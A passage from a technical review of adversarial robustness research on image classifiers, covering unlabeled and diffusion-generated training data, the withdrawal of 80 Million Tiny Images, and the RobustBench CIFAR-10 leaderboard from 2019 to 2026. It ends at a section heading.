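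Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. They did not try more than 500,000 because the collection held few other relevant images and they lacked the computing power. They also warned against extrapolating from these results, since they hadn't tuned the training for each size. One of their runs, with 40,000 extra images, did worse than the baseline.

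### Images from other sources

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, studied extra images that come from a different distribution. In a generalized Gaussian model, they measured the mismatch as the distance between a class average in the unlabeled data and the corresponding average in the labeled data, divided by the distance between the two unlabeled class averages. If this ratio is below a constant no larger than ¼, on the order of ε²√d·log d unlabeled examples are enough for 1% robust error, nearly as few as with matching data. If the ratio is ½ or more, the robust error can be as high as 49%, close to the 50% of random guessing. This can happen, for example, when the unlabeled classes are separated along a different direction from the labeled ones, so that the pseudo-labels divide the unlabeled data in a way unrelated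 to the original classes.

Unlabeled data from a distant source can still help if the same few features separate the classes in both the labeled and unlabeled data. Deng and colleagues showed that a learner can use the unlabeled data to find which m of the d coordinates matter and discard the rest. The number of labeled examples it needs then grows with √m instead of √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The learner thus gets from data the kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues had thought a designer might supply.

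To test easily collected images, Deng and colleagues gathered 500,000 pictures in a few hours by searching Bing for terms related to the CIFAR-10 classes, and called the set Cheap-10. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the set's labels on only 68% of the pictures. Robust self-training with Cheap-10 gave 58.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the published TRADES network and almost 4 points below what Carmon and colleagues had obtained from the same number of Tiny Images. On SVHN, the gain from extra images shrank as Deng and colleagues added more random noise to them.

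Uesato and colleagues measured a similar loss. In their experiment with 4,000 labels, they replaced the 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with 32,000 Tiny Images. Robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, still 16 points higher than with no unlabeled images. Extra images therefore help less the further they are from the test distribution.

### Pseudo-label quality as the possible bottleneck

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, argued that wrong pseudo-labels limit these methods. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, their ordinary classifier correctly labeled only about 73% of the remaining images. Adding more unlabeled images didn't improve its accuracy, because the classifier never learned from them.

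To fix this, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks together before assigning any pseudo-labels. The networks learned to agree on the unlabeled images, but each also trained on adversarial examples made to fool the other, which kept them from becoming identical and repeating each other's mistakes. This raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90%, and both clean and robust accuracy improved. They used small networks and tested them with at most 20 steps of PGD, so the size of the improvement may differ for stronger networks and attacks.

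Uesato and colleagues had found much less sensitivity to wrong labels. They gave 16,000 images pseudo-labels from classifiers of varying quality, and robust accuracy stayed roughly level as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% of the labels wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no unlabeled images. In ordinary training, however, accuracy fell by nearly 0.8 points for each additional point of label error. Their explanation was that the network mainly learns from the extra images to keep its answer stable under attack, and it can learn this even from an image with the wrong label.

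The two findings can be reconciled, because the classifier of Zhang and colleagues was wrong on 27% of the images, just outside the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. Label quality probably does limit robustness when only a few thousand labels are available, but it can't explain much of the gap that remains with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The classifier that Carmon and colleagues used for pseudo-labels was right on 96% of the test images, yet their robust network was still 27 points less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. The supply of relevant images and the size of the network were likelier limits at that stage.

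### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The supply of images soon shrank, because at the end of June 2020 Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman took down 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection they had created. Its search terms were nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and no one had checked the terms or the pictures by hand. Earlier that month, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had reported that the terms included racist and misogynistic slurs, with photographs of people filed under them. The creators explained that there were too many pictures, and that they were too small, for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of every offensive one. They asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

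CIFAR-10 remained in general use, but researchers could no longer properly draw extra images from its original source, which had been the best one. They therefore couldn't use that source to test whether 5 million extra images would help more than 500,000. Web searches like the one behind Cheap-10 gave less useful images, so researchers turned to images sampled from generative models, which they could train on CIFAR-10 alone.

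## Experiments with generated images

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones of the same kind. Trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it can produce millions more for training a robust classifier. Between 2020 and 2023, the use of generated images raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside images from 57.14% to 70.69%.

### From 50,000 images to 50 million

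The 2023 figure comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the 50,000 labeled images.
2. Sample up to 50 million new images from it.
3. Give each new image a label.
4. For smaller sets, discard the images whose labels look doubtful.
5. Mix generated and real images in every training batch and train adversarially.

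A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the algorithm takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise e:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;e .$$

A network then learns to predict e from the mixture. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls towards zero, so the network trains on images ranging from almost clean to almost pure noise. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step.

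Generated images can be labeled in two ways. If the diffusion model was trained without labels, an ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training. Wang and colleagues mostly used a class-conditional model instead, which learns from labeled images and generates images of a requested class, which serves as the label.

To build a set of one million images, they sampled five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the 20% of each class with the highest confidence scores. For larger sets, they kept every image they sampled. Each training batch contained 30% real images, or 20% when the generated set exceeded one million.

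Each epoch has 50,000 images, however many generated images are available. In the longest run of the largest network, with 2,000 epochs and 50 million generated images, the network trained on each real image 400 times and on each generated image 1.6 times on average. At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, sampling the 50 million images would take about four and a half days on four graphics processors, and training the network would take about two weeks on eight.

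### The first gains and the blurry images

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, March 2021) reported 64.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data, using one million images from an early diffusion model called DDPM. Later that year Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, with 88.74% clean accuracy, by sampling 100 million images and training for 2,000 epochs. The same architecture, a 70-layer network with 267 million parameters, had reached 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with real ones from the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images collection, so generated images had caught up with that collection.

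Adversarial training gains little from ordinary data augmentation methods such as mixup, which produce images close to the originals. Gowal and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra images have to differ from the training set while still coming from roughly the same distribution.

To test this, they used a very crude generator. For each class, they compressed each of its 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates, computed the average and covariance, and drew 100,000 random points from the matching Gaussian distribution. The resulting pictures are coloured blurs. Making these pictures 20% of each training batch raised the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network from 54.4% to 55.4%.

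This gain is small, and 20% was the best of several proportions of blurs. Ten runs without the blurs had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so one point is a little more than two standard deviations. But every proportion between 10% and 50% helped. Robust accuracy fell when the blurs outnumbered the real images.

### Diffusion models against other generators

Gowal and colleagues then compared the blurs with four real generative models, all trained only on CIFAR-10. Two of them, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed code for images and generates new ones by decoding random codes. They generated one million images with each model and tuned the mixing ratio separately for each.

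| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian blurs | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7% |

FID, the usual measure of how far generated images are from real ones, puts the last two rows in the wrong order. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found the same mismatch in a larger comparison. For each of seven generators, they trained a small network only on a million of its images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, StyleGAN images 45.0%, and images from the other five GANs between 32.4% and 43.5%. Training on the 50,000 real images gave 48.7%. By FID, StyleGAN ranked above DDPM, and the generator with the third-highest robust accuracy ranked last.

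When each batch mixed real and generated images, their 34-layer network reached 60.6% with DDPM images but 52.5% with StyleGAN images, slightly less than the 53.1% of a published network trained without generated data. Gowal and colleagues had gained almost 4 points from StyleGAN2. Separate tuning of the mixing ratio may explain some of that difference, because a poor ratio can cancel the benefit of a weaker generator.

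Sehwag and colleagues also proved that a classifier's robustness on generated images is close to its robustness on real images if the two distributions are close. They measured robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose each real image is paired with a generated image of the same class. If the two images are a distance s apart and the nearest error to one is a distance r away, the nearest error to the other is at most r + s away. So average robustness on real and generated images differs by at most the average distance within the pairs. The smallest such average over all pairings is the conditional Wasserstein distance.

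That distance is hard to compute from samples, so they instead trained a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. Without the attacker, even a four-layer network did this almost perfectly for every generator. With the attacker, its accuracy fell towards 50% as the perturbation radius grew. It fell fastest for DDPM, whose images became nearly indistinguishable from real ones after tiny changes. The area between this accuracy curve and the 50% line was 0.06 for DDPM, 0.32 for StyleGAN and 1.55 for the worst GAN. This area ranked all seven generators correctly, although seven generators on one dataset are a small test.

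### A better diffusion model

Two years later, Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept nearly the same training method. The FID of the images fell from 3.28 to 1.82. With one million EDM images, a 28-layer network reached 63.4% robust accuracy, the same result Gowal and colleagues had used 100 million DDPM images to get with that network. With 50 million EDM images, the 70-layer network reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy.

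Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images for the 28-layer network but always trained it for 400 epochs. The middle column gives robust accuracy at the epoch they chose using held-out images.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, chosen epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
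| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first half-million images, which also eliminate robust overfitting. Increasing the number to 50 million adds less than 2 points. Wang and colleagues think the gain levels off because the network is too small to use so many images.

Short training also limits robustness. With 20 million images and larger batches, lengthening the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the same network from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the length to 800 epochs lowered the best result by more than a percentage point. At 1,600 epochs, five million images gave 66.3%, 20 million gave 67.1% and 50 million gave 67.2%. A large generated set helps mainly by allowing longer training, and 20 million images are enough for a network of this size.

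The 70-layer network improved from 65.5% with one million images to 70.69% with 50 million. The 50-million-image run was also five times as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training.

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of noise-removal steps. With 5 steps, FID was 35.5 and robust accuracy was 57.8%. Ten steps lowered FID to 2.5 and raised robust accuracy to 62.8%, and 20 steps gave the best results, 1.8 and 63.4%. Further steps made FID slightly worse and lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Image quality therefore made little difference to robust accuracy once FID was below about 2.5. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.12 points.

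Lower FID did not always give higher robust accuracy, even among images from EDM. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.5 gave 62.8% robust accuracy, while the best unconditional images, with an FID of 2.0, gave 62.5%. The unconditional images needed pseudo-labels from a classifier, and some of those labels were probably wrong. Label errors do limited harm, however. When Gowal and colleagues labeled DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74% accurate, the 28-layer network still reached 58.2%, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

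The ratio of real to generated images matters less than its prominence in the recipe suggests. With one million generated images, a mix with 30% real images worked best, and training on generated images alone beat training on real images alone. With five million, 20% real images beat 30% by 0.05 to 0.2 points, about the size of the run-to-run variation. Data augmentation beyond ordinary cropping and flipping did not raise robust accuracy further.

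### Certified robustness

A stronger attack than AutoAttack could lower all these figures. Sehwag and colleagues therefore also measured certified accuracy, using the same noise-and-vote method as Carmon and colleagues, which certifies a radius in Euclidean distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of up to 2/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of at most √3,072 × 2/255, or about 111/255, so a certificate at that length covers any ℓ∞ attack of that size.

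At this radius, Sehwag and colleagues certified 66.2% of test images after training with ten million generated images, compared with the 63.8% that Carmon and colleagues reached with half a million real ones. Clean accuracy was 80.4%, about the same as with the added real images. The benefit of generated images therefore doesn't come from a weakness in the attacks, at least at this small radius.

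### Generator and classifier as one algorithm

The generator adds no new photographs. Training the generator and then the classifier is a single learning algorithm that takes 50,000 labeled images and some random numbers and returns a classifier. The 2018 lower bound for the Gaussian model covers every algorithm of this kind, so where the bound applies, generated data can't reduce the number of real examples needed below it.

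The worked example at the size of a CIFAR-10 image shows why. Suppose a generator centres its two clouds on the single training example and its mirror image, uses the correct noise level, and samples a million points. With the mirror-image cloud flipped back, the points average to almost exactly the original example, so the robust error stays at about 41%.

The CIFAR-10 networks of 2018 were not at such a limit. Their robust accuracy was at most 47%, and Wang and colleagues later reached 70.69% from the same 50,000 images. The images therefore contained enough information for much higher robustness, but the training methods of 2018 failed to extract it. Gowal and colleagues similarly described their aim as making fuller use of the information in the original training set.

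This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to a learner with prior knowledge. Suppose the generator in the worked example correctly assumes that all 3,072 coordinates of the class average are equal. It then has only one number to estimate, and averaging the single example over its coordinates reduces the noise from 4.47 to about 0.08. The resulting weights are all equal, so they point in exactly the right direction, and one example is enough to make the robust error negligible.

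Diffusion models have built-in assumptions, for instance in their convolutional layers. Researchers developed these designs over years of work on photographs, including CIFAR-10, and often choose between versions by FID, which relies on a network trained on ImageNet. In that sense the pipeline draws on more than the 50,000 training images. But choosing among a few settings can reveal very little about particular test images, so it can't explain a gain of more than 13 points.

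The data shortage that Schmidt and colleagues described was real for the algorithm they used, adversarial training of a classifier on its own. Half a million extra images improve such a classifier whether they come from the web or from a generator. Wang and colleagues reached 62.8% robust accuracy with 500,000 generated images, compared with 59.5% for Carmon and colleagues with as many Tiny Images, partly because of a newer training method. But a shortage for one algorithm doesn't show that the dataset is too small for every algorithm, and the 2018 experiments on photographs couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

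New photographs can still help far more than generated ones when the original training set has few images per class. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on those images alone, and a million samples from it raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Using a model trained on all of ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet is drawn, raised it to 31.3%. Better sampling quality could explain some of the gap, but the second model was also trained on many more photographs of the same classes. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore depend on having 5,000 images per class, enough for a generator to learn from.

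### Explanations for the gain

Generated images improve robust accuracy partly by reducing overfitting. Without them, the 28-layer network ended training with a robust generalization gap of nearly 60 points, and its robust test accuracy fell 9 points from its peak. Early stopping avoids that fall but still leaves the network at 54.4%, so the rise in peak accuracy to 64.5% with generated images needs another explanation. Any useful extra data would also reduce overfitting, but it is harder to explain why pictures derived from the same 50,000 images are useful.

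The generator's prior is the most likely explanation for why generated images improve robustness. When classifiers were trained only on samples from one of seven generators, all trained on the same images, their robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 53%, so the result depends on how well the generator generalizes. Diffusion models may also learn more from each photograph, because they have to predict 3,072 noise values for every noisy copy of it, while a classifier only has to predict which of ten classes it belongs to. The generated images then pass on to the classifier what the generator has learned about the distribution of images.

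Gowal and colleagues examined how well generated images cover the space near real data. They took 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated ones, and found the nearest neighbour of each generated image in the feature space of an image-recognition network. With an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each set.

| Source | Nearest neighbour in training set | In test set | In generated set |
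|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% |

In feature space, the mixup images lie close to the training set, and the BigGAN images lie close to one another. The DDPM images are as close to test images as to training images, which suggests that the model hasn't just memorized its training set. Gowal and colleagues caution that distance in this space is an inaccurate measure.

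They also proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator only has to produce every kind of realistic image with some probability above zero, no matter how many unrealistic ones it adds. The conditions are that the classifier has unlimited capacity, the pseudo-labels are right on all realistic images, and the generator never samples an adversarial example. This explains how blurs could help. For a network of limited size, the generated distribution has to match the real one more closely, since unrealistic images use up capacity.

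One simulation treated BigGAN's images as the real distribution and trained networks on a mixture of 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, with the BigGAN images drawn from a growing number of classes. When all ten classes were present, the largest network was 17 points more robust than the smallest. Large networks can evidently learn from a small amount of realistic data mixed with a lot of noise. On CIFAR-10 itself, though, the 28-layer network gained 0.9 points from blurs and 6.3 from DDPM images, so at that size, data that covered the distribution without being realistic helped little.

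Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) analysed the same two-stage method theoretically in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studying how the benefit depends on attack strength and generator quality. A good generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, and a poor one still helps to some extent, which agrees with the results on CIFAR-10. Xing (2025) extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, though for regression rather than classification.

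A perfect copy of the real distribution may not even be the best training material. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, returned to the Gaussian model and asked where a generator should centre its clouds. Let μ be the true class average, and suppose every coordinate of it is at least ε. The best robust weights follow the shrunken class average, which here is μ − ε**1**, where **1** is the vector of ones. A classifier that averages its training data learns these weights if the generated clouds sit at

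$$\pm\, c\,(\mu - \varepsilon\mathbf{1}), \qquad c > 0 .$$

A larger c moves the classes further apart and lowers the robust error even more. In the 50-dimensional example from Dan and colleagues, the attacker can erase all coordinates but one, and such a generator would leave out the erasable ones. With enough samples, the averaged classifier's robust error would then fall from 19.9% to 15.9%, the lowest possible.

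To place its clouds there, a generator needs a good estimate of μ, which must come from the same training data. The result therefore shows how to present the information to a simple learner, not how to obtain more of it. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues steer a diffusion model to generate images that are easier to tell apart, and they report better results on image datasets.

### Learning from the generator's internal representations

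If generated images help by passing on what the generator has learned, a classifier might also learn it without seeing any generated images. Huang, Chen and Lin tried this in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) by using the diffusion model's internal activations, the values its network computes while predicting the noise.

During adversarial training, the classifier receives an attacked image while a frozen diffusion model receives the original with a little noise added. An extra loss term decreases as the classifier's internal representation, after passing through a small trainable network, becomes closer in direction to the diffusion model's. Only the classifier is kept after training, so the method adds no computation at test time.

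The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without this alignment. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, a network that splits the image into small patches and relates them to one another. The other networks are convolutional.

| Generated images | Network | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 layers | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | 28 layers | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | 28 layers | 67.3% | 67.9% |
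| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Alignment improved robust accuracy in every row. Without generated images, it raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. That robust gain is much smaller than the 9 points that the 28-layer network gained from a million generated images. Alignment also helped less when generated images were used, which suggests that the two methods give the network some of the same information.

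In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the same type of network to classify the same kind of noisy images instead of removing the noise, and used its activations as the alignment target. The 28-layer network with a million generated images reached 62.6%, less than it had without any alignment. So the useful features come from learning to generate images, and training on noisy images isn't enough.

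The diffusion model's features alone are not robust. A simple classifier on the frozen features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but much worse than an adversarially trained one. Adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion model's own encoder gave 55.8%, hardly better than the ordinary 34-layer network.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images work. They counted the directions in its representation that a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network needed 14, one trained with generated images needed 11, and one trained with alignment alone needed 42. They suggest that generated images may concentrate what the network learns into fewer directions because these images are easier to classify than real ones. This conjecture rests on a handful of networks, but it is compatible with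 the small effect of image quality below an FID of about 2.5.

The evidence on ImageNet is mixed. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.9 points from five million generated images with a 152-layer network, and almost nothing with a 50-layer one. Huang and colleagues gained 4.9 points, from 49.4% to 54.3%, using four million generated images and a modern convolutional network, and alignment added another 2.1 points. But their network started from weights pretrained on a separate image collection, so this gain, unlike the ones on CIFAR-10, doesn't show how much a learner can extract from the original training set alone.

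## The leaderboard record from 2019 to 2026

RobustBench tests networks from many teams with the same attack, so its CIFAR-10 table is the best record of how far robust accuracy has risen since 2018. Some entries differ in only one or two respects, and comparing them gives a rough idea of where the gains came from.

### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench admits only models that AutoAttack can assess reliably. Its maintainers run AutoAttack and also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, they want the best known robust accuracy for each model. The table therefore ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced.

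*Initial Query*, a language-model test on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, contains a 2024 copy of the whole CIFAR-10 table, which shows why the additional attacks matter. One 2021 entry added a neural differential equation block to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial images made for the original network lowered its score to 64.20%. If RobustBench had ranked models by AutoAttack alone, this entry would still have been first in 2024.

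However, adaptive attacks can't replace AutoAttack as the standard test. The FAQ of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* calls them "very time-consuming" and says they "cannot be standardized".

Scores from before AutoAttack shouldn't be ranked with AutoAttack scores, and no fixed correction would make them comparable. The TRADES network fell from a reported 56.6% to 53.08%, while four other published defences in the leaderboard's 2024 copy scored below 2%. The best network from Gowal and colleagues, whose evaluation had already included AutoAttack, stayed at 66.10%.

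The extra-data flag marks only outside images. The copy lists networks trained on 50 million generated images as having no extra data, with a note beside the title about the generated images. The 26.5% of CIFAR-10 entries that *VanillaBench* counts as using additional data is therefore lower than the share trained on more than the original 50,000 images.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Four recent results continue the series that began with extra real and generated training images. Peng and colleagues modified the wide residual network in *Robust Principles* (2023). Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used scaling laws to choose a larger network and training set. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues altered that network after training in *MeanSparse* (2024). Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale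 Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

The table also includes a network that an earlier team led by Gowal trained on real outside images in 2020. All figures are for a radius of 8/255. In a name such as WRN-70-16, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a basic network.

| Year | Team | Network | Parameters | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
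|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 36M | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal's earlier team | WRN-70-16 | 267M | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 100M generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 50M generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | modified WRN-70-16 | 267M | 50M generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
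| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | about 366M | 300M generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | the same WRN-94-16, altered | about 366M | the same 300M | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(The 366 million follows from the depth and width of the network.)

The 66.10% from Gowal and colleagues was a record only among entries that didn't use outside images, because a network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* had reached 66.56% with outside images in March 2021.

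Wu and colleagues measured the 74.97% themselves with AutoAttack, and their results table gives 74.94% for what appears to be the same model. RobustBench doesn't seem to list the model. Its clean accuracy is 95.76%, while the highest among the 98 CIFAR-10 entries in *VanillaBench* is 95.23%.

In July 2026, the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, and the altered WRN-94-16 was still first. Research has continued, but in February 2026 Huang and colleagues still described Wang and colleagues' 2023 recipe as the state-of-the-art framework. The best CIFAR-10 result from Huang's group was 72.0%, from a network less than a third the size of the ViT-L/2.

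### CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Euclidean attacks

RobustBench has three other main tables, and MeanSparse also leads each of them.

| Table | Previous record | MeanSparse | ViT-L/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 86.06% |

In 2023, Wang and colleagues set the previous records on CIFAR-100 and for the Euclidean attack. The Euclidean record was 80.53% at the end of 2020. A large transformer called Swin-L held the earlier ImageNet record.

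CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and its best robust accuracy is about 30 points lower. Two of the top models on it, the ViT-L/2 and the MeanSparse model, have clean accuracies of 82.45% and 75.17%, although their robust accuracies are less than a point apart.

### More from the same 50 million images

Peng and colleagues' modified architecture scored 0.38 points higher than Wang and colleagues' network, with the same number of parameters, generated images and epochs. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that further changes to wide residual networks would bring little improvement. They kept the generated images that Wang and colleagues had released but used a different type of network.

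Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, has 85 million parameters, about a third as many as WRN-70-16, and needs 22 billion operations per image instead of 39 billion. It did slightly better than both convolutional networks when trained for the same number of epochs. Wu and colleagues then varied its size and the length of training.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
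| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Switching to the larger network added 0.9 points, and training it five times as long added another 2.8. Tripling the smaller network's training time added 1.2 points. If that gain grew with the logarithm of the number of epochs, training the smaller network five times as long would add about 1.8, so the larger network seems to benefit more from long training. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the 10,000-epoch run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. It would use each generated image about eight times and each real one about 2,000 times.

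Wu and colleagues also varied the mix of real and generated images, training ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which gives higher figures than AutoAttack. With only real images, the network had 56.9% robust and 77.2% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose to 71.3% with half generated images, 73.5% with 80%, and 73.8% with 90%, then fell to 73.6% with only generated images.

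The transformer therefore depends heavily on generated images, though the 17-point difference exaggerates this. Wu and colleagues always tested the last version of the network rather than the best one, so the run with only real images probably suffered from robust overfitting. They also concluded that transformers need more data because the best share of generated images was 90%, compared with 80% for wide residual networks, but an accuracy difference of a quarter of a point is too small to support that.

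Some of the improvement may have come from the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Wang and colleagues had used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and Wu and colleagues switched to a newer optimizer called Lion. A WRN-28-10 reached 67.42% robust accuracy with Lion and 67.31% with SGD. With SGD, the ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy. The transformer therefore needs Lion, but Lion doesn't explain its lead, at least if the result for the smaller convolutional network also holds for WRN-70-16. Other settings mattered less. For example, raising the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss from 2 to 6 changed robust accuracy by about 0.6 points.

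### A gain without further training

MeanSparse doesn't change the weights of a network. Amini and colleagues run the training images through the finished network once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel just before each activation function. They then insert an operator that replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

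The reasoning is that values near the mean are common and carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit small shifts among them. A single number α, usually around 0.2 to 0.4, sets the width of the band around the mean for the whole network. If α is too large, clean accuracy falls. Collecting the statistics took 95 seconds for WRN-70-16.

The operator raised the WRN-94-16 from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain of 1.57 points. It raised Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 by 0.72 points to 71.41%, slightly above the result for Peng and colleagues' modified architecture.

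This gain calls for caution because the operator's output is constant inside the band. Its gradient there is zero, so an attack that follows gradients loses part of its guidance. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masking could explain the improvement against such attacks, and they ran two further tests on a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.3% with α = 0.2. Their adaptive PGD attack, which avoids changing values the operator would block, lowered the gain from 2.3 points to 2.0.

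These tests suggest that most of the gain is real for the ResNet-18, but they are weaker evidence for the record network, which is about thirty times as large. Square Attack also succeeds on far fewer images than gradient attacks do, so its results are weak evidence of worst-case robustness. A natural further check would be to craft adversarial images on the unaltered WRN-94-16 and test the altered version on them, which is the method that exposed the differential-equation entry.

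### Dividing the gains by cause

The entry of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, so the record has risen by 31.24 points. One path through the leaderboard divides this into six steps:

| Step | Main change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 44.04% → 56.17% | better training of a WRN-34-10 on the same 50,000 images | 12.1 |
| 56.17% → 57.14% | larger network, different training recipe | 1.0 |
| 57.14% → 66.10% | 100 million generated images | 9.0 |
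| 66.10% → 70.69% | better image generator, half as many images | 4.6 |
| 70.69% → 73.71% | larger network, more and better images, longer training | 3.0 |
| 73.71% → 75.28% | MeanSparse | 1.6 |

The first step ended in 2020 with a method that trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to the images.

Generated images account for about 13.6 points, or just over two-fifths of the total, plus an unknown part of the fifth step. That share depends on the order of the steps. Wang and colleagues found that long training helps only when there are many generated images, so the gain from combining the two can't be divided between them. The steps also include smaller recipe changes.

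Networks trained without added images improved little after the first two steps. In the 2024 copy of the table, the best network trained with neither outside nor generated images has 58.09%, less than a point above the best of 2020. Over the same period, the best entry with generated images reached 71.07%. This strongly supports the view that the training images were the main limit by 2020, although the generated images contained no new photographs.

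After 2023, Wu and colleagues improved on the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues by 4.3 points with the same 50 million images, while Bartoldson and colleagues gained 3.0 points with 300 million. The first result relies on many generated images, but it shows that gains of this size didn't require a larger set.

The robust generalization gap has shrunk but not closed. Amini and colleagues measured the WRN-70-16 with one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The network had 94.7% robust accuracy on the real training images and 73.5% on test images, a gap of 21 points compared with about 50 in 2018. It may have partly memorized the real images, since it trained on each one hundreds of times. The gap doesn't measure its accuracy on the generated images, most of which it saw only once or twice.

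### Gain per year and per tenfold increase in images

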